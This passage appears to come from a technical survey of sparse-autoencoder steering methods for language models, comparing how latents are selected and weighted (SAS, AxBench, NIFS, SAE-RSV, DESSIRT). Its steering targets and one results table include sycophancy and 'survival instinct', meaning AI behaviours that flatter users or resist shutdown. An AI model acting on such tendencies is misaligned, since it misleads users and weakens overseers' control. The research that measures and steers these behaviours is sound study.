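Many studies of SAE steering use one latent at a time, so the choice of latent is critical. Xie chose candidate latents that ranked among the most active when a prompt contained an instruction, but not when the instruction was absent. He compared them with a dense vector much like CAA's, the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction.

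When the task was to answer in JSON, the dense vector got the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to comply 97.56% of the time. The best single latent reached 43.9%, and another, also labelled as related to JSON, scored 0%. When the task was to write in lower case, the dense vector reached 95.56%. Two latents came close, at 91.11% and 92.22%, though neither appeared related to lower case, so a latent's label was a poor guide to its effect in both tasks.

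Xie reports that SAE latents outperformed dense vectors in mathematics on the base versions of Gemma 2. Steering at a constant strength tended to make the model repeat single words, so he started with strong steering and reduced it with each new token. This started the model on a step-by-step solution and then let it continue largely on its own.

The best-known dispute concerns AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025. In each test, a model follows an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while being steered towards a concept, such as baseball. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of them gets zero. Steering with SAE latents did worse than simple baselines, and much worse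 than prompting the model to mention the concept.

The 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, puts much of this down to how AxBench used the latents. It made two main changes:

- **Labels:** AxBench relied on existing labels that language models had written for the latents. The reply instead matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, looking for a latent that fired often on posts tagged "baseball", for example, and rarely on others. It then dropped latents with little expected influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.
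- **Strength:** AxBench used one strength for all latents. The reply tried values from 100 to 575 for each latent and chose the best one separately, scoring it on answers that had played no part in the choice.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to the score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but it still did not match prompting. The choice of concepts probably also contributed to the gain. *Steering LLMs?* started from latents that already matched a tag and seemed likely to affect the output, whereas someone steering towards a particular concept has to work with whatever latents the SAE has.

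Neither study tested SAS. Both steered with a single latent chosen for its label, whereas SAS uses a set of latents chosen from contrasting answers. Both also measured whether a model mentioned a topic, which is a different task from making it more corrigible or less sycophantic. Still, the finding that latents need different strengths is relevant to SAS, which multiplies every entry of its vector by the same λ.

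## What does a larger autoencoder change, and what limits the method?

Bayat and colleagues also built SAS vectors with SAEs of increasing size, and larger SAEs tended to give sparser vectors. As with steering, their claims became more cautious between versions. In February 2025, they wrote that scaling "improves monosemanticity of SAS vectors", which suggested more reliable interventions. In the abstract of the COLM version, they reported a trend towards greater sparsity, "approaching ideal monosemanticity", and made no claim about reliability.

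The reported trend shows only that the steering vector has fewer non-zero entries when the SAE is larger. Monosemanticity, the claim that each entry stands for one concept, is an interpretation of this trend, since a vector could have a single non-zero entry whose latent responds to several unrelated concepts. Showing that steering improves would take a separate test of the model's behaviour at each SAE width.

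When autoencoders differ in width, which vector is sparser can depend on whether sparsity means the number or the proportion of non-zero entries. A vector with 100 non-zero entries out of 16,384 is 0.61% non-zero. One with 200 out of 131,072 is 0.15% non-zero, but it gives an experimenter twice as many latents to inspect.

### Why wider SAEs can give sparser vectors

Part of the trend may come from the threshold τ. Let L be the average number of latents active on a positive completion, at the token where SAS reads the activation. The firing rates of all the latents add up to L, and a latent needs a rate of at least τ to pass, so the number N that pass is limited:

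$$\sum_i r^+_i = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le \frac{L}{\tau}$$

With L = 100 and τ = 0.7, at most 142 latents can reach the threshold on each side, positive and negative, whether the SAE has 16,000 latents or a million. If a wider SAE keeps L at 100 but has more specialised latents, each latent tends to fire on fewer completions, so fewer latents reach the threshold.

This is an improvement if the latents that drop out are irrelevant to the behaviour. But wider SAEs can also split a concept into several narrower ones. Suppose a small SAE has one latent for agreeing with the user, which fires on 90% of sycophantic completions. A wider SAE might have separate latents for agreement about politics, philosophy and science, each firing on 30%. At τ = 0.7, SAS keeps the small SAE's latent and discards all three of the wider SAE's. Steering gets worse, even though the vector is sparser and the wider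 SAE's latents are more specific.

Lowering τ to 0.3 would bring the three latents back, along with others that only reflect the topics of some questions. A fair comparison of widths would therefore tune τ separately for each SAE and use SAEs with similar values of L.

Extra width also has benefits. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found that the latents in a larger SAE either carry information that the smaller SAE lacks or more sparsely represent information it already has. They were also able to add only the latents with new information to the smaller SAE. The new information matters because SAS cannot steer a concept that has no latent. In principle, adding only these latents would let SAS steer more of a behaviour without splitting the latents it already uses.

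### Interpretability and control

Even if wider SAEs have more interpretable latents, those latents might not steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test whether interpretability and steering performance are correlated. The SAEs covered three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token.

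To score interpretability, a language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. To score steering, Wang, Hu and colleagues steered with 100 latents from each SAE, one at a time, and scored the answers on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale.

They then compared every pair of SAEs and calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation unrelated to the SAS threshold τ. Without ties, it is

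$$\tau_{\text{Kendall}} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable SAE steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (a rank correlation of 0.298).

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative at about 520 and 820. Each figure is rough because it comes from only 15 SAEs.

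Wang, Hu and colleagues next selected latents by their effect on the model. They amplified one latent at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and favoured the latents with the largest changes in either direction. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen2.5 3B. They tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

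They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after this selection, but the evidence is weaker than the claim. The near-zero correlation (−0.069) is between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's score, not between interpretability and the final score. If more interpretable SAEs start slightly ahead and all SAEs improve by the same percentage, the more interpretable ones still finish ahead.

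All 90 SAEs had about 16,000 latents, so the study did not test width. It also steered with single latents, whereas SAS combines many. But its results do undermine the assumption that making latents easier to interpret will make them much better for steering.

The link is weak partly because a latent can respond to a concept without doing much to produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates latents that mainly reflect the input from those that affect the output, and uses this distinction to explain why earlier work got poor results from SAE steering. SAS selects latents entirely by when they fire. A latent that fires reliably once a sycophantic answer is in the text may pass the threshold even if strengthening it would not make the model write such an answer. Testing each latent's effect on the output would address this, but would require extra runs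 of the model.

### Dependence on a particular SAE

SAS also needs an SAE trained for the right model and layer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limitation for their own SAE-based method in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. Public collections such as Gemma Scope cover some popular open models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. They trained these on the base model, so the latents may not describe the chat version's activations well.

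The alternative is to train an SAE for the chat model. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained one with 65,536 latents on 77 million activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Training on one layer takes far less work than covering a whole model, but it still requires the model's activations, which outsiders cannot access for closed models.

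Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different latents, because training starts from random weights. The list of latents in an SAS vector therefore depends partly on which SAE is used, and someone using another SAE might explain the same behaviour differently.

The steering effect does not have to differ as much. Without the two filters, any accurate SAE would give a decoded vector close to CAA's. With the filters, this is not guaranteed, because one SAE may have a single latent that passes τ where the other has several that do not. If two SAEs exist for the same layer, an experimenter could build the vector with each and compare the decoded directions.

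### Other ways to choose latents

Several later methods also compare positive and negative examples but choose latents differently. None of their papers uses SAS as a baseline, so it is unclear which of these methods would outperform it.

Zhao and colleagues' method, SDCV, uses the differences between latents to clean up a dense vector. It keeps the latents that best separate positive from negative examples and filters out the others as noise. It then computes the steering vector either as a difference in averages or as the direction of a trained linear classifier. Filtering raised the success rates of these two standard methods by 4 to 16%.

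#### Recovering split latents

Like the SAS threshold, ranking latents individually can miss the parts of a split concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined four ranking methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The methods ranked latents by the difference in average value, the difference in firing rate, both together, or how much information a latent's value gave about the model's behaviour.

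Steering with more latents helped at first, but success then levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of the resulting sets of 100 steered better than the top 100.

To find out what the rankings missed, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish positive from negative activations and compared its direction with that of each latent. The top-ranked latents were usually among the most similar to the classifier's direction, but so were several low-ranked ones. They attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave latents with similar steering effects but very different scores.

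The proposed remedy, neighbour integrated feature selection (NIFS), starts with the top-ranked latents and adds others that point in similar directions. It multiplies each added latent's entry by its cosine similarity to the closest top-ranked latent, so more distant neighbours have less influence. NIFS improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, though half of the gains were below 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama 2's text less toxic, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

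The same approach could repair an SAS vector if at least one part of a split concept passed the threshold. In the sycophancy example, it would have no latent to start from at τ = 0.7, because each of the three parts fires on only 30% of completions.

Liu and colleagues' results are also encouraging for SAS more generally. Without added neighbours, the four methods beat CAA in 20 of 24 comparisons, and all four losses came on one task with Gemma 2 2B. The vectors these methods produce closely resemble SAS vectors, except that the methods do not automatically discard latents that fire often on both positive and negative examples.

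#### Trained classifiers and small datasets

*SAE-SSV* (2025) uses classifiers to select a small set of latents relevant to a task, then learns a steering vector restricted to that set. Like YaPO, it learns the vector's entries instead of computing them by averaging. It outperformed CAA and three other dense methods at steering sentiment, truthfulness and political polarity.

SAE-RSV is designed for small datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, start with a CAA vector made from 50 pairs and refine it in two steps:

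1. A language model reads the description of each latent that is more active on the positive examples and judges whether it is relevant to the behaviour. SAE-RSV subtracts the irrelevant ones from the vector.
2. SAE-RSV looks for missing latents whose descriptions resemble those of the relevant latents, checks them, and adds their directions to the vector.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the method on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, with 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. The table gives the share of answers that showed the target behaviour. In the table, "LoRA" refers to fine-tuning on the same small dataset.

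| Behaviour | Unsteered | CAA | LoRA | SAE-RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Corrigibility | 88% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Myopic reward | 24% | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| Survival instinct | 72% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

SAE-RSV came first on every behaviour, but with 50 questions, each answer is worth two percentage points, so the smaller leads are uncertain. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tuned the number of added latents and the weights of the vector's three components separately for each behaviour.

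The SAE-RSV paper found that 93.6% of the latents in its original vectors were irrelevant, and that the vectors captured only 42.2% of the relevant ones. SAS would probably include a smaller share of irrelevant latents, because its threshold removes latents that fire on only a few examples, whereas SAE-RSV starts with every latent whose average activation is higher on the positive examples. But SAS cannot add relevant latents that its examples don't activate.

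Small datasets also make the SAS threshold unreliable. If a latent's true firing rate is 0.7, an estimate from 50 completions has a standard error of about 0.065, so chance largely determines whether latents near the threshold pass. With 1,000 completions, the standard error falls to about 0.014.

SAE-RSV's reliance on descriptions carries a different risk. In Xie's experiments, the latents that worked best for lower-case writing did not appear related to it, so a filter based on descriptions could have removed them.

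#### Comparing firing rates directly

Morise's method, DESSIRT, replaces fixed cut-offs with a measure of how much a latent's firing reveals about which dataset a text came from. If a latent fires at rate p in one dataset and q in the other, its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the latent fires. The score is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if the latent always fires in one dataset and never in the other.

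This measure gives positive scores to some latents that SAS discards. At τ = 0.5, SAS discards a latent with firing rates of 0.9 and 0.6 because both sides share it, and one with rates of 0.3 and 0 because it fires too rarely. The first scores 0.09 bits and the second 0.17, so the rarer latent carries more information.

DESSIRT also accounts for overlap between decoder directions. It estimates how a steering vector would change the firing rates of all latents, including those not used to build it, by decoding the vector and passing the result back through the encoder's weights. It then adds latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining divergence from the target data. A cap on divergence from a wider collection of text rules out latents that would push the model too far from normal language.

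Morise tested this by steering the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as its causes or alternatives. At the best steering strengths, the model asked the intended kind of question more than 90% of the time for four of the seven kinds. DESSIRT beat Morise's reimplementation of SDCV on six of the seven kinds with Llama and on most of them with Gemma 2 9B. Stronger steering eventually made the questions less fluent or badly formed, and this began at lower strengths for questions about causes and evidence.
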